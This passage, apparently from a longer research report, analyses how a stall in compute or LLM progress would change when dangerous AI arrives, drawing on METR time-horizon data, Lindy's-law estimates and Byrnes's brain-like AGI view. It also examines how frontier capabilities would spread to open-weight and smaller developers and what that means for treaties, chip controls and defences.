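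Multiplying the twelve years that the model takes after a 2027 freeze by the 5x slowdown gives about sixty years, though this is a crude estimate and not a model run. A separate calculation used the project's estimates of software efficiency for a scenario in which the leading lab loses 90 percent of its compute and chip supply is also attacked. ASI arrived about 7.5 years late, but only six months late if the lab lost the compute shortly before a developer finished training ASI.

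### Why none of the models predicts "never"

In all of these calculations, an early stall delays the milestone by years, and sometimes by decades. It never prevents the milestone permanently, but that follows from how the calculations are built. Under the idea-production law, efficiency keeps rising while research continues, so it eventually passes any fixed target. The forecasters then place the milestone at a finite point on the scale that today's models are advancing along, which guarantees that someone reaches it.

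The AI Futures Project has become less confident about that second step. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) says that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The update adds two other ways to locate the milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both still assume that the milestone lies somewhere ahead on a current trend. The project's forecasters allow for longer waits than their model produces. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2085. With his settings, the model gave the same chance that it would arrive after 2062.

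The length of the delay depends mainly on how much AI contributes to research. Whitfill and colleagues leave this contribution out, so their forecast applies only while compute limits progress more than labour does. The AI Futures Model includes it, but assumes that AI coders, however many a developer has, can raise research effort at most 15-fold without more compute for experiments. This limit matters most during a freeze, and the estimates behind it come largely from asking researchers to imagine working with much more or less compute than they have.

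### Do newer measurements fit the forecasts?

The seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues started from is out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. If growth of 10x a year had continued from late 2025, the one-month horizon expected in 2029 would arrive around the end of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute, and the four-year delay would mostly disappear.

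The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for succeeding. They can increase that spending so quickly only while reinforcement learning uses a small part of their compute, so the analysis predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If that explanation is right, the recent jump came from growing compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' theory would suggest.

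A November 2026 METR report, based on an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal research, is harder to reconcile with their theory. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If METR is right, AI is already helping to drive progress, which Whitfill and colleagues assumed would not happen.

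The public can't check much of this. METR's best guess attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The report also covers only one company, which was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's statement about training compute doesn't by itself rule that out, because spending on experiments could have risen faster.

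If METR is right, AI has also sped up research sooner than the AI Futures Model predicted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect an AI that can fully replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

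The 2027 freeze caused a nine-year delay because the automated coder was still about three years away. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the automated coder is much closer, so a freeze at the start of 2027 would work more like the 2029 freeze in the table. Compute would have to stop growing very soon to delay the automation of AI research by much, though a later freeze could still lengthen the stage that follows.

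The estimated growth rate of time horizons holds up fairly well to statistical scrutiny, but the estimates of the horizons themselves don't. METR's original method treated the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, progress by that factor takes about five months, and it would take longer during a stall. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

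Extending the time horizon may also take more effort at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who fit a power law across the easy stretch could overestimate the effect of additional compute on the horizon and so predict delays that are too short. Outside that stretch, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the power law requires.

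A larger uncertainty is whether success on these tasks carries over to research. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did better at coding, where a computer can check the answer. In the AI Futures Model, slow progress in research judgement would lengthen the gap between the automated coder and an AI that can replace researchers, giving a freeze more time to take effect.

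Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He puts the 80 percent time horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster.

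A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At four months each, closing it would take 20 months, or more than three years if slower compute growth halved the pace. A freeze that looks late on METR's scale could therefore be early for the work that AI developers need to automate. In that case, the delay would be closer to the nine years in the 2027 run than to the one year in the 2029 run.

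## What if dangerous AI needs a new idea rather than more computing power?

The models in the last section place dangerous AI further along the trend today's systems are following. They are little help with a stall in which compute keeps growing but larger AI systems stop gaining the abilities that matter. That stall would last until researchers found a better method.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, report a fairly broad consensus that today's approach to building AI will not reach human-level AGI. Developers now train a large transformer on human text, refine it with reinforcement learning and freeze its parameters before release. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, lists the missing capabilities as a much larger working memory, reliable decision-making, and continual learning, meaning learning that continues after release. They regard these as extensions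 of current methods. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for bigger changes, such as an entirely new architecture, and think such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that current models lack the capabilities needed for broad economic value, but that he still expected actual AGI within a decade or two.

### Alexander's forecast from Lindy's law

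In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander granted, for the sake of argument, that LLMs can never become AGI, and estimated how large the missing advance would have to be. He expects AGI to be a neural network because the brain is one, and he thinks it will probably use deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He concludes that the field needs, at most, another advance as large as the transformer, which is nine years old, or deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

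To turn those ages into waiting times, he used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. Here the thing is the period without a comparable advance. Let *a* be the number of years since the last one and *T* the full gap between that advance and the next. If we have no idea where in the gap we are, the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than *t* exactly when *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, which is the same as *a*/*T* being less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance that a number picked evenly between 0 and 1 falls below that value is the value itself, so

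P(wait longer than *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

There is a 50 percent chance that the advance takes longer than *a*. There is a 25 percent chance that it comes within *a*/3, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning, as Alexander says. But there is also a 25 percent chance that it takes longer than 3*a*, which is 27 years for the transformer and 48 for deep learning.

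Alexander points out that three to five years is about as long as people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take. But the rule gives only a one-in-four chance of a wait that short, whereas those people actually expect it. He also calls the rule "a useful upper bound", which is hard to reconcile with a one-in-four chance of waiting into the 2050s or 2070s.

The result also depends on the version of the law. The version above sets the even-odds wait equal to the current age, while *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, makes the average remaining life proportional to age. If the average wait equals the current age, the formula becomes the square of the one above. The even-odds wait for a transformer-sized advance then drops from nine years to under four, and the chance of waiting more than 27 years drops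 from 25 percent to 6 percent. Nothing known about AI research favours one version over the other.

### Which advances should count?

The choice of starting date matters even more. Alexander's list of landmarks in the development of modern LLMs also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early network with several layers, and the step-by-step reasoning that models learned in 2024. The table applies the first version of the rule to four of his landmarks.

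| Most recent comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Even odds within | 25% chance of waiting longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

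Someone who thinks reasoning models need one more improvement of the same size should expect that improvement by about 2028. The last row applies to anyone who, like Byrnes, thinks AGI lies outside deep learning altogether. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he notes that the brain's networks are not "deep" in the relevant sense, although experts disagree about whether that matters.

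Long waits have happened before. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of the next landmark by 1985. That landmark, deep learning, didn't come until 2010, and the rule would have given a 21 percent chance of a wait at least that long.

Alexander chose his landmarks by working backwards from LLMs, which biases the estimate in both directions. People often recognise an advance only years later. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, so the next comparable idea may already be in a little-read paper from 2023. He thinks most of those five years went into scaling up, and that a new method would not need to repeat them because the data centres already exist. On the other hand, the rule estimates the wait for some advance of a given size. The next one could be as important as the transformer and still not provide whatever is missing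 for AGI.

In MIRI's note, Yudkowsky guessed that ASI is zero to two transformer-sized innovations away. Under the nine-year rule, there is a 31 percent chance that one such innovation takes more than twenty years. If researchers need two in sequence, and the rule applies to each wait separately, there is an even chance that both arrive within about 28 years and about a 60 percent chance that they take more than twenty. If zero, one and two are equally likely, the chance of waiting more than twenty years is about 30 percent. MIRI says it would be surprised by a wait that long, so it must expect ideas to arrive faster than the rule implies.

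### Would more researchers find it sooner?

MIRI and Alexander both expect researchers to find the new idea, because the field has grown so much. Alexander accepts that ideas get harder to find, but says fields usually add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant. The AI field has added researchers at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems will soon contribute too.

The rule can account for this if we measure age in work done instead of years. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of researchers has grown 1.6-fold a year since 2017. Then half of all the work since 2017 was done in the last year and a half. If the growth continues and ideas get no harder to find, the chance of another transformer-sized advance within the next year and a half is about one half.

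Alexander's own list casts doubt on that. A small field took seven years to get from deep learning to the transformer, but a far larger one has produced nothing he ranks as equal in the nine years since. One explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find faster than the field is growing. In that case, the gaps between breakthroughs have stayed this short only because the field kept expanding, and they would lengthen if disappointed investors stopped funding that growth.

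Another explanation is that hardly anyone has been looking for a new idea. Alexander argues that the labs have little reason to look while scaling still works. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect paradigm shifts to come when current methods hit a ceiling. If this is right, this kind of stall would start the serious search, and we can infer little from the nine quiet years about how long that search would take.

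Both explanations are probably partly right. Labs have recently shown that they can change direction quickly. Genewein and colleagues say that over the past year the stages after pretraining, which often use reinforcement learning, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute. But labs already knew how to use that technique, and they had already built the models they applied it to. Alexander expects a few months of trying things. That is plausible for another change of this kind, but much less so if nobody yet knows what to try.

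### Byrnes's low-compute view

Byrnes thinks the missing idea is a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less one uniform learning algorithm and is built from about 100 million repeating units. *Foom & Doom 1*, his June 2025 essay, argues that the design must be fairly simple because it fits in a small genome, and that evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned any of them into a program that can do what a person can.

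Compute plays a small part in this view. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could learn to human level on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the training compute of the LLMs of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, which would take a little over three weeks to do that much computation at peak speed.

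He expects little warning before ASI. Once the new method does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, he guesses that reaching ASI will take zero to thirty person-years of further work, and two years at most. LLMs learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and he thinks that whatever gets it to human level would also take it beyond that level. He thinks such a system is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but adds that nobody knows.

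On this view, a stall in LLMs would barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The researchers who matter are testing small models and publishing the results, so they don't need giant data centres or the investors who pay for them. A stall might even make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Byrnes thinks a new method will struggle to get attention until it does something LLMs can't, which would be easier if LLMs stopped improving. He also worries that researchers trying to replace LLMs will present themselves as allies of people who campaign against LLMs.

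Byrnes still holds this view. When he withdrew the word "plateau" in June 2026, he said he basically stood by the rest of the essay. A month later he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* saying that the steady algorithmic gains in LLMs, to the extent they are real, come from LLMs' reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. If so, measured rates of algorithmic progress don't help predict when the new method will arrive.

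### What does a lifetime of thinking cost?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay gave a reason to expect AGI fairly soon even if LLMs fizzle. A person's brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, which the commenter priced at about $200,000, falling to about $30,000 in five years. An H100 chip does about 10^15 calculations a second at its peak, so it would need about 83,000 hours to do that many. At $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year contract in March 2026, that comes to about $196,000. The $30,000 figure assumes that chips keep improving nearly as fast as they have lately. If they improved 20 percent a year, the price after five years would be about $80,000.

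This would explain why nobody found the brain's method earlier. Until recently, computers were too slow for a researcher with the right idea to test it at full size. Alexander's starting dates would also be misleading, because those years shouldn't count as years of failed search.

But GPT-4's training used about 67 lifetimes' worth of compute by this estimate, and GPT-4 was not AGI. Byrnes would say that this shows LLMs use the wrong algorithm. We would also see this if a lifetime's calculations were only a small part of what makes a person intelligent. A baby starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The $200,000 leaves out that search and covers only one attempt by someone who already has the right design. Trying a million designs at full length would cost $200 billion at the same price, which is less than half of what the four big cloud companies invested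 in the first nine months of 2026, but evolution tried far more than a million.

Researchers may need far fewer attempts than evolution did. They can reason about designs, copy what neuroscientists learn and drop bad candidates early, as the earlier evidence on the compute behind algorithmic discoveries suggests. Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm is simple and that people learn most of their abilities during their lives. If instead evolution built a lot of specialised machinery into the brain, researchers would have to rediscover it piece by piece. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the lifetime figure supports the view that compute is no longer the obstacle but is little help in estimating how long the design will take to find.

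The commenter was cautious for this reason, and put the chance of AGI within ten years at around 20 percent if current progress fizzles. The Lindy rule gives a 53 percent chance of an advance as big as the transformer in the same period, and a 38 percent chance of one as big as deep learning.

Byrnes's strongest evidence is that brains exist, but this kind of evidence has been a poor guide to when a technology will arrive. The Sun runs on fusion, yet the wait for fusion power has been long. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, and he mentions that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has remained unproved for years despite a million-dollar prize. That example supports a long wait at least as well as a sudden discovery. Forecasters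 also sometimes expect too long a wait. As MIRI notes, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

A long comment on *Foom & Doom 1* challenges the idea that compute will hardly matter. The commenter expects researchers to first get an inefficient version of any new method working, using far more compute than the finished version needs, and probably to combine it with LLMs. In that case, over a year before anyone could train an ASI on a gaming chip, someone with a large cluster would have a system that automates much of AI research. The commenter also doubts the comparison with AlphaZero, estimating that going from the level of a skilled human player to far beyond the best one takes about 30 to 300 times more compute. If this is right, a stall in LLMs leaves the discovery date uncertain, but the companies with the largest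 data centres would still get there first, and a cut in compute would still slow them down.

### What evidence would separate these views?

Byrnes thinks LLMs will never be able to do all of the following without any human help: write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. An LLM-based system that did this would show that no new idea was necessary. His view would gain support if models kept getting better at tests with checkable answers but remained poor at long projects of this kind.

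Attempts at continual learning may give an answer sooner. Readers on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about why LLMs lack it. One suspected the obstacle is mostly economic, because a company that replaces its model every couple of months gains little from teaching the old one. Another, following Byrnes, thought developers can't add the ability to a system that learned by imitation and would have to build it in from the start. If scaling stalled, the same model would stay in use for years, so the economic obstacle would disappear. Success within a year or two would fit Alexander's forecast of a short interruption. If several well-funded labs tried and failed for five years, the longer interruptions in the table would look more realistic.

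The amount of compute used for the first successes would help settle the dispute between Byrnes and his critic. If Byrnes is right, a small team will use at most a few dozen chips to train a system on about as much experience as a child gets, and that system will do something LLMs cannot. If the critic is right, early versions will work only on large clusters, and the compute they need will fall over several years. Byrnes expects his kind of system to look unimpressive until at most two years before ASI, so years without visible progress would be only weak evidence against him.

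## Who would have frontier-level AI after a long stall?

If the leading developers stalled, others would have time to catch up. As long as chips or algorithms improve, training a model as good as today's best keeps getting cheaper, so after ten or twenty years many more companies, governments and private groups could afford to train one. The danger would depend partly on how many of them could make the remaining advance to dangerous AI, and on whether the rest of the world had prepared.

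### Two effects of cheaper training

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could sort a standard collection of photographs with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine what such falls in cost do to the distribution of AI. They write a model's performance *p* as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

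where *i* is spending on training compute, f_h reflects price-performance and f_a reflects algorithmic efficiency. The access effect is that reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more actors can do it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach abilities that nobody has had before.

AI capabilities can spread quickly to more organisations. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models by 2024, each with more compute than GPT-3.

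If the frontier stopped completely, the performance effect would end for the leaders while the access effect continued for everyone else, and the gap between them would close. A plateau, in which more compute no longer yields the abilities that matter, comes closest to this. Pilz and colleagues call it a performance ceiling and give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Since then, better methods have barely helped the leaders but have let others reach the same level.

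Flat spending doesn't close the gap in the same way. In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, nobody's budget grows, but the leaders stay ahead because improvements that help small developers also help large ones. A company that spends $1 billion on training still has a hundred times the effective compute of one that spends $10 million. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tenfold gain adds 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so this gap amounts to 30 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

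But flat spending would stop the gap from widening. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies, widening their lead. In a stall, smaller developers could narrow the gap by spending more, since raising another $90 million is much easier than raising another $9 billion. A legal cap on the size of training runs would narrow it faster, because only the largest developers would hit the cap.

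### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give the clearest picture of how fast AI abilities spread, because developers can't take them back after release. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the frontier had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

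The average gap on the capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the leading labs don't always release their best models.

For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, estimates that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as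 a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

The lag may have stopped shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months on cyber tests, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, and suggests that the reason may be distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model refuses to help with hacking, its outputs contain little hacking to learn from.

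A lag of a few months indicates how soon others could match the frontier if it stopped moving. By the same 15-point rule, the 8-point gap corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective compute. If spending stayed flat and chips and algorithms each improved 49 percent a year, developers of open-weight models would need about a year and a half to close that gap. They would also have to keep publishing their models. Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 in 2023 but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026.

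Models that run on one person's computer lag further behind. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. She doesn't give a measurement, but an example in Epoch AI's data fits. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, has 9 billion parameters, which take up 4.5 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits each and so fit on an ordinary gaming card. It scored 119.5 on the capabilities index, against 126 for the first version of GPT-4, released fifteen months earlier, and used about a fiftieth of GPT-4's training compute. The leading open-weight models are much larger. At 4 bits per parameter, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B would need almost 120 gigabytes, more than any gaming card has.

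### Why is catching up so cheap?

MIRI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, far more than the 3x usually given for algorithmic progress. For each level of ability, it identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to measure how fast the minimum fell. The median across levels was 16x a year, a halving every 2.9 months. A weighted average was 60x, a halving every two months. MIRI forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

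Followers have an advantage over the leader because they know the goal is achievable and often know roughly how the leader achieved it, from published papers or former employees. They can also distill the leader's model, which gives them good training data that the leader had to work out for itself. The first model to reach a given level is often inefficient, though, so comparing later models with it somewhat overstates the followers' advantage.

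In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, with training compute estimated at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Six and a half months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10^24, or 86 times less. But OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 a month after Grok 4 with about 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less compute than GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

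MIRI's estimate may also be too high because a newer reasoning model can match an older model with less training compute by spending more compute on each answer. Developers may also train newer models specifically for the tests in the index. The upper end of MIRI's range therefore probably overstates how fast the total compute needed for a given ability falls, though the evidence still points to a rate above 3x.

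Distillation helps followers match the leader much more than it helps them overtake it. During a stall, followers might catch up at roughly MIRI's rates and then slow to the frontier's pace.

### A billion-dollar model for a million dollars

Suppose the best model at the start of a stall cost $1 billion to train, and a small company wants to train an equally good one for $1 million. If algorithms keep improving 3x a year and chips 1.49x, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year, so the thousandfold drop the company needs takes a little under five years.

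That is too fast for a stall with flat spending, which would slow algorithms too. In the middle case of the idea-production law, where λ and β are both 1, the gain in algorithmic efficiency after *t* years is

A(t) = 1 + g × (e^(ct) − 1) / c

where *g* is the continuous growth rate of algorithms when the stall begins (ln 3, about 1.10) and *c* that of chips (ln 1.49, about 0.40). The cost of training falls by A(t) × e^(ct), which reaches 1,000 after about seven years. By then chips have become 19 times cheaper and algorithms 52 times better. If algorithms didn't improve at all, the company would have to wait 17 years for chips alone to do it.

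| Algorithms | Years if chips improve 49% a year | Years if chips improve 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep improving 3x a year | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Slow down because spending is flat | 7 | 14 |
| Stop improving | 17 | 38 |

The right-hand column uses the rate that seemed more reasonable for a long stall. So the wait could plausibly be five to about fifteen years, and longer only if better algorithms didn't reach the company.

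The fastest row is consistent with past falls in cost. The cost of sorting photographs fell from $1,000 to $5, or about 3.8-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take a little over five years. Two years after GPT-3, a company called Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the cost, a rate at which a thousandfold fall would take six years. MIRI's forecast of 20x a year, combined with chips that improve 49 percent a year, would cut the wait to two years, with a range of just over one year to six.

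These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's experiments in 2024 took about nine times as much compute as its final runs, by the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier. A newcomer that copied known methods would need far fewer experiments. If it needed as many, the combined cost of the experiments and the final run would take another year and a half to fall to $1 million in the fastest case, and almost six more years if chips alone improved, at 49 percent a year.

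### What could slow the spread?

The access effect works fully only if everyone gets the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers have become more secretive. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and algorithms, but in 2023 it published almost none of this for GPT-4. Improvements then spread when they leak, when staff change employers, or when someone else has the same idea. If secrecy were perfect and outsiders had no ideas of their own, the small company would be in the bottom row of the table.

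A team at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, found that researchers have needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the biggest algorithmic advances, so small developers may depend on the leaders for them. Epoch AI also thinks that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better training data, which a company can keep to itself more easily than an idea. Other developers can get around some of this through distillation, because a model's answers show what it learned from the data.

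Perfect secrecy is unlikely to last through a long stall. Researchers who lost their jobs would take what they knew to new employers, and leading developers would have more to lose from theft of their methods if they no longer expected to find better ones. Anyone who stole a model's parameters would not have to train a model themselves, and Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and perhaps large terrorist groups to try to steal those of leading models.

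Chip controls, such as US limits on exports to China, work much better against large projects than small ones. Toner thinks that they could limit how many countries or companies can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier training needs, but that they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, $1 million rents about 50 H100s for a year. A government would have trouble tracking every group of 50 chips.

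Smaller developers also get less from each dollar. They probably pay more for computing than companies that design their own chips, and large training runs are difficult to engineer and need experienced people. Those people would be easier to hire if a stall sent them looking for work.

Running a model costs money too, but this is less of an obstacle than it used to be. At the developers' list prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did less well than the others. A criminal group could afford any of these. Running millions of copies at once, for example to automate AI research, would still require a large data centre, which relatively few organisations would have.

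### Would more holders make restraint harder?

After a long stall, many more people might have today's frontier models than have the resources to build better ones. Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper after the first model has it, so policymakers who want to control it have to watch more and more people. The most capable systems at any time still need a lot of compute, so policymakers can watch a handful of large projects.

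If today's frontier models are not yet dangerous, their spread matters mainly because it brings more developers within reach of the next step. How many more depends on what that step requires. A thousand small companies with old models make little difference if it takes a $100 billion cluster, but almost all of them could try if, as Byrnes expects, it takes a new idea and ten H100s.

The more developers are able to continue, the more likely it is that at least one does. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of resuming the push for dangerous AI in a given year. The chance that at least one resumes is then about 3 percent a year with three developers and 26 percent with thirty. This calculation assumes their decisions are independent, but they would all face the same shortage of money or ideas, and a revival at one company would encourage the others. A few determined companies could also pose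 more of a risk than many with little interest in continuing.

Voluntary pauses face the same problem. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few actors have the dangerous abilities. The longer it had to last, the more developers would gain those abilities and need to cooperate. Even if every leading company recognised that a certain kind of system could not be controlled and refused to use it, someone else could eventually build one.

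Governments could limit training runs by treaty, but the limits would have to tighten over time. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP to keep some ability out of reach. If algorithms improved 3x a year, the cap would have to fall 243-fold in five years, to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, to have the same effect. Google used about that much to train Gemma 2 9B, and 13 H100s running at peak speed could perform that much computation in a year.

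A stall that also slowed algorithms would partly offset the problem it creates, because the cap would be much easier to enforce. In the middle case with flat compute, efficiency rises 12-fold in ten years, so the cap would have to fall only to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching that cap would take about 260 H100s running for a year. Inspectors would still have a hard job, but finding a few hundred chips is more realistic than finding thirteen, and they would have twice as long to prepare.

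Nuclear weapons show why the size of the necessary equipment matters. Writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argue that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Toner asks readers to imagine that bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes a similar point, that when people run AI on their own machines, outsiders cannot monitor whether it is helping them with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

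Deterrence between states also becomes less useful. Some strategists propose that states discourage each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, but this depends on having a large, identifiable target. Two great powers might still agree on rules for the projects they control, and a stall would give them more time to negotiate. Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together since 2019, and participants have written essays on whether their governments could cooperate against AI misuse by non-state groups. Such cooperation would become more important but harder to enforce as more groups gained access to frontier-level AI.

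### Time to build defences

Toner calls the time between an ability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare for misuse, because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests helping power and water operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment for an outbreak. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

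Bernardi and colleagues group such measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack. In the case of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, governments can discourage attackers by agreeing to prosecute them across borders (avoidance), operators can use AI to find and fix weak points (defence), and cities can rehearse restarting the grid after a successful attack (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues recommend repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and checking whether those responses worked.

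A stall would help with this mainly by slowing the arrival of new threats. Toner doubts that society could cope if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a possible loss of control all came within a few years. If the frontier barely moved for a decade, defenders could spend it on threats they already understood. They may need about that long, since governments took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood.

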